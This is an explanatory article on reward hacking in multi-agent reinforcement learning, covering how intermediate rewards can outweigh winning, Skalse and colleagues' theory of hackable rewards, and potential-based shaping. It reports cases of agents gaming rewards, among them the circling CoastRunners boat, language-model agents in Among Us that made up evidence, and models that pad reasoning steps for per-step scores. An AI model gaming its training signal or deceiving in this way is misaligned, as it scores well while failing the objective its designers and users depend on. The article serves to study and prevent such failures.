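# Reward hacking from intermediate rewards in sparse-reward multi-agent reinforcement learning

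## Sparse rewards, several learners and intermediate goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in a shared environment, as teammates, opponents or both. Often the only reward that reflects what the designers want is the one for winning or losing, which arrives once, at the end of the game. Such a reward is sparse, and agents learn from it slowly. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate goals, such as holding the ball, capturing a position or changing another player's mind. Agents sometimes learn to collect these added rewards without winning more games, or even while losing, which researchers call reward hacking.

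### What a single result can teach

Among Us, a game about a hidden saboteur, illustrates the difficulty. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a version for language models to play. Four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates have tasks to finish, while the imposter kills crewmates and is the only player who knows everyone's role. When a player reports a body, the survivors meet, speak twice each, and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates get a reward of +1 if they finish all the tasks or eject the imposter, and −1 if they lose, which happens once they no longer outnumber the imposter.

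If a crewmate says that Green was walking away from the room where the body lay, and the crewmates go on to win, the +1 reward doesn't show whether the message helped. The others may have ignored it, or the win may have come from the tasks. Votes are also hard to judge. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a correct vote can still end in a loss, and a wrong vote can end in a win if enough other players choose correctly. One player's record of a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and the reward for all of it is a single number.

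The final result of a game is a weak signal of whether a particular kind of message helped. Suppose the message raises the crewmates' chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, telling that difference from luck takes roughly 10,000 games with the message and 10,000 without it. This estimate covers only one kind of message and assumes that nobody else's play changes in the meantime. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also describe the final result as a sparse signal that entangles dialogue, beliefs and group decisions.

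### Policies, returns and discounting

The state of a game is the whole situation at one moment, including where everyone is, which tasks remain and who the imposter is. An action is what an agent does next. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available to the agent. Crewmates cannot see the full state, so their policies depend on the history of what they have observed and done.

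An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over a game, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations: γ is the weight the agent puts on the future, or 1 − γ is the probability that the game ends after any given step. Under either interpretation, γ is part of the problem definition, so a designer who changes it gives the agent a different task.

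Discounting greatly reduces the value of late rewards. With γ = 0.99, a win worth 1 is worth about 0.37 from a hundred steps away and less than 0.01 from five hundred, so earlier rewards count for more by comparison. Language model training commonly avoids this by setting γ to 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harmless when every episode has a finite length, but it also describes rewards in that setting as still sparse, typically zero at every intermediate step, followed by one score at the end.

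### Games with several learners

With one agent, the aim is simple to state: find the policy with the highest expected return. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this picture "solipsistic", because any other agent in it can only be a fixed part of the scenery. Littman proposed using Markov games instead, which game theorists had studied since the 1950s under the name of stochastic games. A Markov game has

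- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) giving the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and everyone's actions;
- a separate reward function for each agent.

At each step, every agent chooses an action, their combined actions move the game to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. In a team game, all the agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so with two players, one player's gain is the other's loss. Among Us combines the two, since the crewmates share a result and the imposter receives the opposite one.

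When several agents learn together, how well a policy performs depends on the other agents' policies. A best response is the policy that gives an agent the highest return when the other agents' policies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. To test for one, Albrecht and colleagues suggest freezing all the policies but one, training the remaining one, and checking whether that agent's return improves. The test has to be repeated for each agent.

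An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. The textbook's example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose which animal to hunt without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first hunter's reward.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare, though the second gives each agent half as much reward. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns 4p on average, and hunting hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so stag is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. At the start of training, when both agents act more or less at random, p is about one half, so hunting stag earns about 2 and hunting hare about 2.5. Each agent therefore shifts towards hare,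 which makes hunting stag even less rewarding for the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists as a known result that agents that learn separately and with some randomness tend towards the safer equilibrium, even when another gives every agent more reward.

### A moving target

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each learn as though the others were part of the environment. From agent i's point of view, the chance of reaching state s′ after its own action aᵢ is then

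Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) × (the probability that the others choose their parts of that joint action),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. The rules of the game, T, stay put. The other agents' probabilities shift whenever those agents learn, and so Tᵢ shifts too. The name for this is non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán is precise about where the simplification holds: it is exact when the other agents are frozen and false when they are learning.

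In rock-paper-scissors, learners that adapt to each other can cycle through strategies. If one favours rock, the other's best response is paper, which in time teaches the first to play scissors. Something similar happens in Among Us. Imposters trained by Sarkar and colleagues learned to accuse other players in the style of the crewmates, and crewmates who had not witnessed the murder sometimes backed them. An accusation is therefore weaker evidence in a game with a trained imposter than in one with an untrained imposter. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the conditions that ensure convergence for a single learner are usually not enough for several, and the known results cover only restricted kinds of game.

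Opponents usually come from self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier copies of themselves. Self-play provides opponents of about the right strength at every stage, and it also means that each agent's opponents change throughout training.

Agents also face the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of an agent's own past actions led to a result (credit assignment over time) and whose actions did (credit assignment between agents). In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, three robots try to pick up items at the same time. Two succeed by working together, the third is too weak and fails, and all three receive +1. The third robot's learning rule then strengthens an action that achieved nothing. Similarly, when the crewmates win a game, a crewmate who voted for an innocent player has that vote strengthened too.

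When rewards are sparse, agents need many games to learn. The other players change over those games, so the early results come from playing with opponents and partners who now behave differently. This is why Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, consider sparse rewards a significantly worse problem with several learners than with one.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Research in this field often uses two quantities from information theory, and a choice between two actions is enough to explain both. Suppose a crewmate is about to vote for either Blue or Green.

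Entropy measures how unpredictable the vote is. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options, and the unit is the bit. An even split between Blue and Green has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has about 0.47, and a vote whose outcome is certain has 0. Designers often add a small entropy bonus during training so that a policy keeps trying different actions. The same formula gives the maximum information in a win or loss, which is 1 bit in general and about 0.72 bits for a team that wins one game in five. The untrained models in the Among Us experiments won less often than that, so their results carried less information.

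Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a set P compared with a set Q, it is Σ P log₂(P/Q). If the crewmate suspected Blue and Green equally before hearing a message and leans 90–10 towards Blue afterwards, the divergence of the new probabilities from the old is about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the message had changed nothing. Swapping the order, to measure the old probabilities against the new, gives about 0.74 bits. A message that pushed the same crewmate 90–10 towards Green would also score about 0.53 bits, whichever of the two was the imposter.

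A KL divergence penalty is commonly used to keep a language model close to the one it started from during training. Sarkar and colleagues applied this penalty to their agents. When it was too weak, the agents began producing random tokens instead of English within a few rounds of training.

### Intermediate rewards and reward hacking

The terminal reward is what an agent receives at the end of a game for winning or losing. Here it also stands for the designers' true objective. An intermediate reward is an extra reward, given before the game ends, for something the designers think contributes to winning. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to the terminal reward to speed up learning.

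Even the simplest reinforcement learning agents in the Among Us experiments received an intermediate reward for completing tasks. This is reasonable, because finishing every task wins the game. But a crewmate doing a task can't see the room and can miss a murder there. If the task reward were large enough, training could in principle produce crewmates that work diligently on tasks but rarely catch an imposter.

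In the Stag Hunt, an intermediate reward can help or harm, depending on its size and on the other player. If each hunter gets an extra 1 for choosing the stag, the stag earns 4p + 1 and the hare earns 2 + p, where p is the probability that the partner chooses the stag. The stag is then the better choice whenever p is above one third, so agents that begin at random drift towards the equilibrium in which both hunt it. A bonus of 3 also does no damage when both hunters are learning from it, because both then choose the stag. But if a learner's partner always hunts hare, the stag brings the learner 3, all of it bonus, while the hare brings 2. The learner's best response is to keep hunting the stag alone, at a true reward of zero.

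That lone hunter is a case of reward hacking because it scores well on the reward used in training and poorly on the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition based on comparing pairs of policies. It also describes a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking always depends on what the designers take the true objective to be. For example, the trained crewmates in Among Us sometimes made up evidence to get the real imposter ejected. This is good play if the objective is to win, but a designer who also wanted honest agents would call it a failure.

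Agents can also play badly for two reasons other than reward hacking. An agent may be learning too slowly, in which case its training reward and win rate are both low, and more games or a better signal should raise them. Or the agents may have settled on a poor equilibrium, like two hare hunters trained only on the true reward. Their returns have levelled off and no agent can improve by changing alone, but there is no added reward to exploit. In reward hacking, the training reward climbs while the win rate stalls or falls, sometimes only after a while. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which both measures rose together before the true reward collapsed, so a good result early in training is weak evidence of safety.

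To tell these cases apart, designers need a held-out win rate, a share of games won that they measure but never use as a training reward. Zhang and colleagues kept one for this purpose when they trained whole teams on intermediate rewards. The opponent matters too. In a symmetric two-player game without draws, an agent playing a copy of its current self wins half the time however well or badly it plays, so that win rate would reveal none of the three failures.

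## How rewards for progress come to outweigh winning

The lone stag hunter gave up a true reward for a bonus of 3, which is large compared with the other rewards in that game. A much smaller intermediate reward can have the same effect if the agent can collect it many times.

### A loop worth more than a win

For example, an agent playing alone could go straight to a goal and win at step 10, which earns a terminal reward of 1 and ends the game. Instead, it could circle indefinitely, collecting an intermediate reward b every second step. The designers might have meant b to reward passing a waypoint on the way to the goal, without noticing that the agent could pass it repeatedly.

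With γ = 0.99, the win is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Circling forever is worth

b(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = bγ² / (1 − γ²) ≈ 49.25b.

Circling is better whenever b is above 0.904 / 49.25, or about 0.018. If a designer sets b at 0.02, the best policy under the combined reward never wins a game, even though the designer probably thinks of a fiftieth of a win as a small incentive.

The agent has no reason to circle for a while and then win. If it makes n circuits of two steps each and then heads for the goal, its return is

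(1 − γ²ⁿ) × 49.25b + γ²ⁿ × 0.904,

a weighted average of the value of circling forever and the value of winning at once. An average can't exceed the larger of the two, so one more circuit is worth it either always or never.

Raising γ, which designers sometimes do to make a distant win count for more, favors the endless loop in this example. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.999 raises the value of the win from 0.35 to 0.99, but it raises the value of the loop from about 4b to about 499b. The threshold above which b makes the loop worth more than the win therefore falls from 0.08 to 0.002.

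These thresholds assume an agent that already knows how to win. A beginner is easier to trap. Suppose b is 0.01, so that circling is worth 0.49 and a skilled agent should leave the loop and win. A beginner that leaves reaches the goal only with probability q, and otherwise gets nothing. Leaving is then worth 0.904q, which is less than 0.49 until q passes about 0.54. Below that point the beginner does better by staying in the loop, where it gets no practice at reaching the goal, so q may never rise. More exploration would help this agent, because winning is the best policy under its training reward, but it would not help an agent with b at 0.02, for which circling is the best policy.

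Most training games have a time limit, and many designers don't discount rewards. With γ = 1 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent can circle for 990 steps and then win, for a total reward of 495b + 1. Any positive b is then enough to make the agent delay winning, but it still wins every game unless something goes wrong while it circles.

### An opponent who can end the game

In a competitive game, something can. Keep γ = 1, and suppose that the agent has a win within reach, worth +1. It can take the win now or go round the loop once more for b. During each extra loop, the opponent has a chance h of winning first, which costs the agent a loss of −1. One extra loop followed by the win is worth

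b + (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−1) = 1 + b − 2h,

so delay pays when b is greater than 2h. The 2 appears because the agent swaps a win for a loss, a difference of two points. The test is the same after every loop, so an agent that delays once will go on delaying until the opponent wins or time runs out.

The table shows this example for b = 0.1 and a limit of 50 loops, after which the agent wins if it still can.

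| Opponent's chance of winning per loop (h) | Best policy under the training reward | Training return | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loop 50 times, then win | 6.0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | Loop 50 times, then win | 4.2 | 61% |
| 0.04 | Loop 50 times, then win | 1.4 | 13% |
| 0.06 | Win at once | 1.0 | 100% |

Against a weak opponent, the agent can farm the intermediate reward, collecting it repeatedly instead of finishing the game. It stops farming once the opponent is strong enough to make farming too risky. The agent loses most often to opponents just below that threshold, which win most of the long games but are too weak to make the agent finish sooner. Farming would not show up in the win rate against a helpless opponent, because the agent would win anyway, or against a strong opponent it had also trained against, because it would have learned not to farm.

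In self-play, h changes during training. An agent that starts out farming against weak copies of itself may stop once those copies learn to attack. But the copies may also learn to farm, in which case neither side tries hard to win and h stays low.

### Four routes to the same result

The two calculations cover two of the ways in which an intermediate reward can outweigh winning. There are four in all:

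- repeatable rewards, which an agent can collect again by undoing its progress and making it afresh;
- delaying the end, when an agent that could win puts it off because its income stops with the game;
- stopping at the subgoal, when an agent reaches the position it was meant to pass through and stays there;
- subgoals that help against some opponents and hurt against others.

An agent that earns a reward for each step on which it is ahead can prolong the episode without repeating a cycle of actions, by keeping its lead instead of finishing the game.

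A team can also learn to stop at a subgoal without a reward loop. Imagine a team that holds a hill with 100 steps left and earns 0.01 for each step it stays there. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the team stays to the end, the game is a draw. If it leaves to attack, it wins 60 per cent of the time and loses 40 per cent, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Attacking is better by the true objective, but in training staying earns 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 and attacking earns 0.2, so the team learns to stay. The hill reward would have to fall below 0.002 a step for attacking to be better in training too.

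The dependence on opponents is harder to remove by design, because it can arise even when the agent collects the reward only once. Suppose a football team gets a single bonus c for pushing its players up the pitch, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Against a cautious team, pushing up raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Against a team that counter-attacks well, pushing up lowers that chance from 50 to 40 per cent, which reduces the expected reward from the match result by 0.2. If c is above 0.2, pushing up earns more total reward against both teams. If the agent trains only against cautious teams, its designers will see the bonus and the win rate rise together and have no reason to suspect a problem.

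### Recorded cases with one learner

The best-known reports of this kind of failure involve a single learning agent, and in each case the failure depended on rewards that the agent could collect repeatedly.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

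Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical version of the bicycle problem. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each pair of steps returns the bicycle to where it was with a net reward of 1. After a little over a hundred such pairs, it has collected more reward than it would by riding straight to the goal. With a bonus of less than 2, each pair would have reduced its total reward.

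The natural fix is to subtract 3 from the agent's reward for each step back. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) generalized this idea into potential-based shaping, and traced several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

A soccer-playing robot is another standard example. Its natural reward is for scoring goals, which a beginner rarely does, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the accumulated reward for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for goals. Although soccer is a multi-agent game, this failure can happen with one robot alone, provided that it can touch the ball, let it go and touch it again.

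OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the circling boat that Skalse and colleagues cite. In the game, CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish a race quickly, and preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but no direct reward for moving along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than an agent could by completing the course normally.

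DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This fits the loop calculation well, but there two rewards compete, and a designer could fix the agent's behavior by lowering b. By OpenAI's account, the CoastRunners agent trained on the game's own score, which consisted of points for targets and did not directly reward progress around the course. Lowering those points would have changed nothing, because the score also needed a reward for finishing.

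None of these cases had a second learning agent. The other boats in CoastRunners were part of the environment, in Littman's sense. The cases are good evidence that agents find high-reward loops, but they don't show what happens when an opponent is learning to punish that behavior.

Training that rewards a language model for each step of its reasoning can be exploited in a similar way. Yang and colleagues describe models that score every step of a solution. If training adds up these scores without discounting, an answer with more acceptable steps earns more than a shorter one that is just as correct.

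### A reward payable once per match

The obvious way to prevent loops is to reward each piece of progress only once. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) does this in a simulated football game built for reinforcement learning research. A full match has eleven players a side and lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps a second. The basic reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. An agent early in training rarely gets the ball past a whole defence and a goalkeeper, so the game also offers a version that adds one-time rewards for progress, called checkpoint rewards.

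The reward scheme divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal. The first time the agent's team has the ball in a region, the agent earns 0.1. Each region gives this reward only once per match, so the total cannot exceed 1, the value of a goal. When the team scores, the agent also receives any region rewards it has not yet collected. Without this rule, an agent that scored from far out would miss the rewards for the regions the ball flew over.

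These rules remove the loop, since carrying the ball back and forth over the same ground earns nothing after the first time. Leaving discounting aside, they also give the team exactly 1 point of checkpoint reward in every match where it scores at least once, however it played. Two such matches can therefore differ in training reward only through their goals. Checkpoints affect the comparison between two matches only when the team fails to score in at least one of them.

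Some distortion remains in those matches. A team that carries the ball through all ten regions but loses 1–0 on a counter-attack ends with 1 − 1 = 0, the same total as a team that draws 0–0 without ever entering the opponent's half, even though the draw is the better result. Because the bonus is capped, it can offset at most one conceded goal per match.

Discounting also favors rewards for progress over goals that come later. Kurach and colleagues settled on a discount factor of γ = 0.993 for two of the three learning algorithms they tested when training with checkpoints. At that rate, a goal more than about 330 steps (33 seconds of play) away is worth less now than the 0.1 reward for reaching the next region, so an agent choosing between them has a reason to take the region.

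In practice, the checkpoint reward mostly helped. The table gives the average goal difference per match after 500 million steps of training, against a scripted opponent at three levels of difficulty. IMPALA and DQN are two learning algorithms.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, goals only | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| IMPALA, goals and checkpoints | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| DQN, goals only | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
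| DQN, goals and checkpoints | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

With IMPALA, checkpoints turned narrow average defeats against the medium and hard opponents into comfortable average wins. DQN gained much less, and did slightly worse against the easy opponent. A third algorithm, PPO, trained for 50 million steps and went from a goal difference of 0.09 to 8.71 against the easy opponent. Goal difference leaves out the checkpoint reward, so these gains reflect better play. But it is not quite a win rate, because a team can raise its average by winning some matches 10–0 while losing as many as before. If the objective is to win matches, a goal is itself an intermediate reward.

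After 20 million steps, by contrast, the IMPALA agents trained with checkpoints were losing to the hard opponent by 2.24 goals a match, while those trained on goals alone were losing by 1.38. The agents with checkpoints also did worse than the others at the other two levels. Perhaps they had learned to push forward before they had learned to defend, or the gap may come from the algorithms' settings, which the researchers tuned separately for each reward. Anyone who judged the checkpoint reward at this point would have rejected it, although it later proved very useful.

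Kurach and colleagues report an exploit that did not involve the checkpoints. A learned policy controls one player at a time, and simple scripts move that player's teammates. An early version of the game included an action for switching to a different player in defence. Policies tended to use it to hand control back to the scripts, so the researchers removed it. Judged by goals, this was not reward hacking, because letting a competent script defend may well be good play. But it kept the researchers from finding out how well the policy itself could learn football.

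Another of their experiments is relevant to subgoals that help only against some opponents. They trained an agent, A, against the medium scripted opponent until it won by an average of 4.25 goals. They then froze A and trained a second agent, B, against it. B beat A by 11.93 goals but lost to the scripted opponent by an average of 0.27. The experiment did not compare reward functions, so it isn't evidence against checkpoints in particular, but it shows that a style of play can win by about twelve goals against one opponent and fail to beat another. A fixed bonus for any part of that style would be the same in both matches.

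### What an unhackable reward would need

Careful rules made the football reward safer, which raises the question of whether a designer could make one completely safe. Skalse and colleagues give the question an exact form. Call the reward used in training the proxy. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. Given some set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

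J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may assign two policies equal returns when one has a higher true return.

This is a very strict standard, and a small invented example shows why. An agent has three plans.

| Plan | True reward | Training reward |
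|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | 1 |
| Hold the ball | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give the ball away | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank winning first among these three plans, and neither ranks holding the ball below giving it away. But a policy can also mix plans at random, as nearly all policies do during training, and the rewards can then disagree. A policy that wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the ball away earns 0.4 under both rewards. A policy that always holds the ball earns 0.5 in training but never wins. An agent that moves from the first policy to the second therefore increases its training reward but stops winning.

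The general argument rests on the fact that a return is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy can expect to take action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The policy's return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. One can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts. Policies with the same true return lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with the same proxy return. If the two surfaces through a point cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. Policies that can choose any probabilities fill the space around a typical point in every direction, so some of them fall inside the wedge. The rewards can avoid this only if their surfaces line up exactly.

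Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can be unhackable on any set of policies with volume in this sense, including the set of all stochastic policies, only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same return, and equivalent rewards rank all the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only a constant reward, but the theorem allows both exceptions. Of the two, only an equivalent proxy can be useful for training, and potential-based shaping is one way to make one. A typical bonus for holding the ball or capturing a position is neither trivial nor equivalent to winning, so it is hackable.

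The theorem still applies when we exclude bad policies that a competent learner would soon abandon. The policies that come close to the best proxy return still form a set with volume, and so do the policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state. In the example with three plans, one policy might win 96 per cent of the time and otherwise give the ball away, while another wins 94 per cent of the time and otherwise holds it. The first earns 0.96 in training and the second 0.97, so the ranking is still reversed even though both policies are very good. The difference is now only two wins in a hundred, but the reversal still meets the definition, which sets no minimum size.

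Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, at least one proxy is unhackable and neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. To find it, they change the true reward gradually into its opposite. Some pair of policies must swap places during this change, and they tie just before they swap. The reward at the first tie treats as equal some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The result covers policies that never randomise, because they form a finite set when the states and actions are finite.

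A designer may not choose such a proxy even when one exists. The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 for each is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the last one alone. In this example, leaving things out is safe only while the omissions are small, and a designer who doesn't know the true values can't tell how much can safely be left out.

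Skalse and colleagues only partly answer which infinite sets without volume allow a useful simplification of the reward. They give one set that does and another where the same simplification fails.

A finite set is realistic when a designer has saved ten policies during training and wants to choose one. The designer could measure both returns for each policy and see whether they rank any of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. This check would not cover any policy produced by further training.

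The theorem concerns only what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They add that their definition may be too strict, because it also counts harmless reversals, in which a policy with a low proxy return happens to do very well on the true objective. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. As evidence of how often reward hacking occurs in practice, they cite 2022 experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. Later researchers have proposed a looser standard based on how well the proxy and the true reward correlate.

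The proofs concern a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, so they apply directly to a multi-agent game when the other players' policies are fixed and the learner observes the full state. Once the opponents can change, even a finite set of policies can be unhackable against some opponents and hackable against others. For example, a team might have two policies, pushing up the pitch and staying back, with a bonus of 0.3 for pushing up. Against the cautious team in the earlier example, pushing up earns more true reward and more training reward, so the pair is unhackable. Against the counter-attacking team, pushing up lowers the true reward by 0.2 but still raises the training reward by 0.1, so the pair is hackable with the same bonus.

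## Potential-based shaping and why it removes profitable loops

Potential-based shaping takes away the circling bicycle's profit by charging the agent for any progress it loses. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state looks. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the true reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. For a team that should capture a hill, Φ might be 0.5 while the team holds the hill and 0 otherwise.

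The best policy under the true reward is provably still the best after the designer adds F. But there is no general guarantee that an agent trained with F will find this policy, and in some experiments agents did not.

### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

Consider an agent that makes three moves. Its shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

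The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. The same cancellation works for a game of any length. If G is the return from the true rewards and the game ends after N moves, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term disappears if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. It also disappears in a game that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero. In both cases

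G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's average return by the same amount. This preserves the order of the policies and the gaps between them. Klassen points out that a policy close to the best under the shaped reward is therefore also close to the best under the true reward.

The potentials cancel within each game, whatever the agent can see. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the result to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. In a game like Among Us, a training program could calculate Φ from the imposter's identity, which the crewmates don't know, without changing which crewmate policy is best.

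### The two-step loop again

Suppose the agent goes from s to a waypoint w and back, with γ = 0.99, Φ(s) = 1 and Φ(w) = 1.2. The move to w earns 0.99 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.188. The move back earns 0.99 × 1 − 1.2 = −0.21, or −0.2079 after one step of discounting. The total is −0.0199, so the agent loses slightly more by going back than it gained by reaching the waypoint. The waypoint's potential cancels out, so the total is (γ² − 1)Φ(s) for any value of Φ(w).

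If Φ(s) is −1 instead, the same formula gives +0.0199, so each circuit yields a positive shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that it is too strong to say that a cycle generates no shaping reward. By the theorem, no policy can earn a higher total return by looping than it could have earned otherwise. The table shows this for the earlier example, in which an agent starting in s can win at step 10 or circle forever.

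| | Win at step 10 | Circle forever | Advantage of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.904 | 0 | 0.904 |
| Φ(s) = 1 | −0.096 | −1 | 0.904 |
| Φ(s) = −1 | 1.904 | 1 | 0.904 |

With a potential of −1, the agent receives a total of 1 in shaping rewards however it plays. If it circles n times before winning, it receives 1 − γ²ⁿ while circling and the remaining γ²ⁿ on the way to the goal. Circling only changes when the agent receives the shaping rewards, and it delays the win.

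### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary to guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. For any other bonus, they construct a small task in which adding it changes the best policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extend the theorem to Nash equilibria in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* and write out a version of this construction with three states.

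Suppose an agent in state A can end the game at once or pass through state B first. The true reward is 0.05 for ending the game directly and 0 for going through B, and the designer's only bonus is 0.1 for entering B. The direct route is better, but in training it earns 0.05 while the detour earns 0.1. In general, if the detour earns Δ more in bonuses than the direct route, the bonuses reverse the choice when the true reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. A potential-based reward can't cause this, because both routes begin in A and finish at the end of the game, so both earn a total shaping reward of −Φ(A).

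This task has no loop, and the agent can collect the bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, likewise warns that one-time milestone bonuses can change which strategy an agent prefers.

The potential-based form is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible set of rules and true rewards. Other bonuses may do no harm in a particular game. For example, if the direct route had a true reward of 1, the bonus of 0.1 would change nothing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of harmless reward changes, which depends on the task.

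A designer who uses a bonus that isn't potential-based therefore needs an argument that it won't make loops profitable in that particular game. With several learners, the argument may stop holding as the other agents' policies change.

### Shaping as a first guess

Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each state and action. This is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. In an algorithm called Q-learning, an agent that moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r changes Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

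r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The error is the difference between what the move now appears to be worth and what the agent thought before.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. In the simplest case, learner A receives shaping rewards and starts with every Q-value at zero, while learner B receives no shaping and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). On the first move, both have the same error, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so they make the same correction. The potential terms come from the shaping reward for A and from the initial Q-values for B. By induction, their corrections stay the same as long as they have the same experiences, and B's Q-values always exceed A's by Φ(s).

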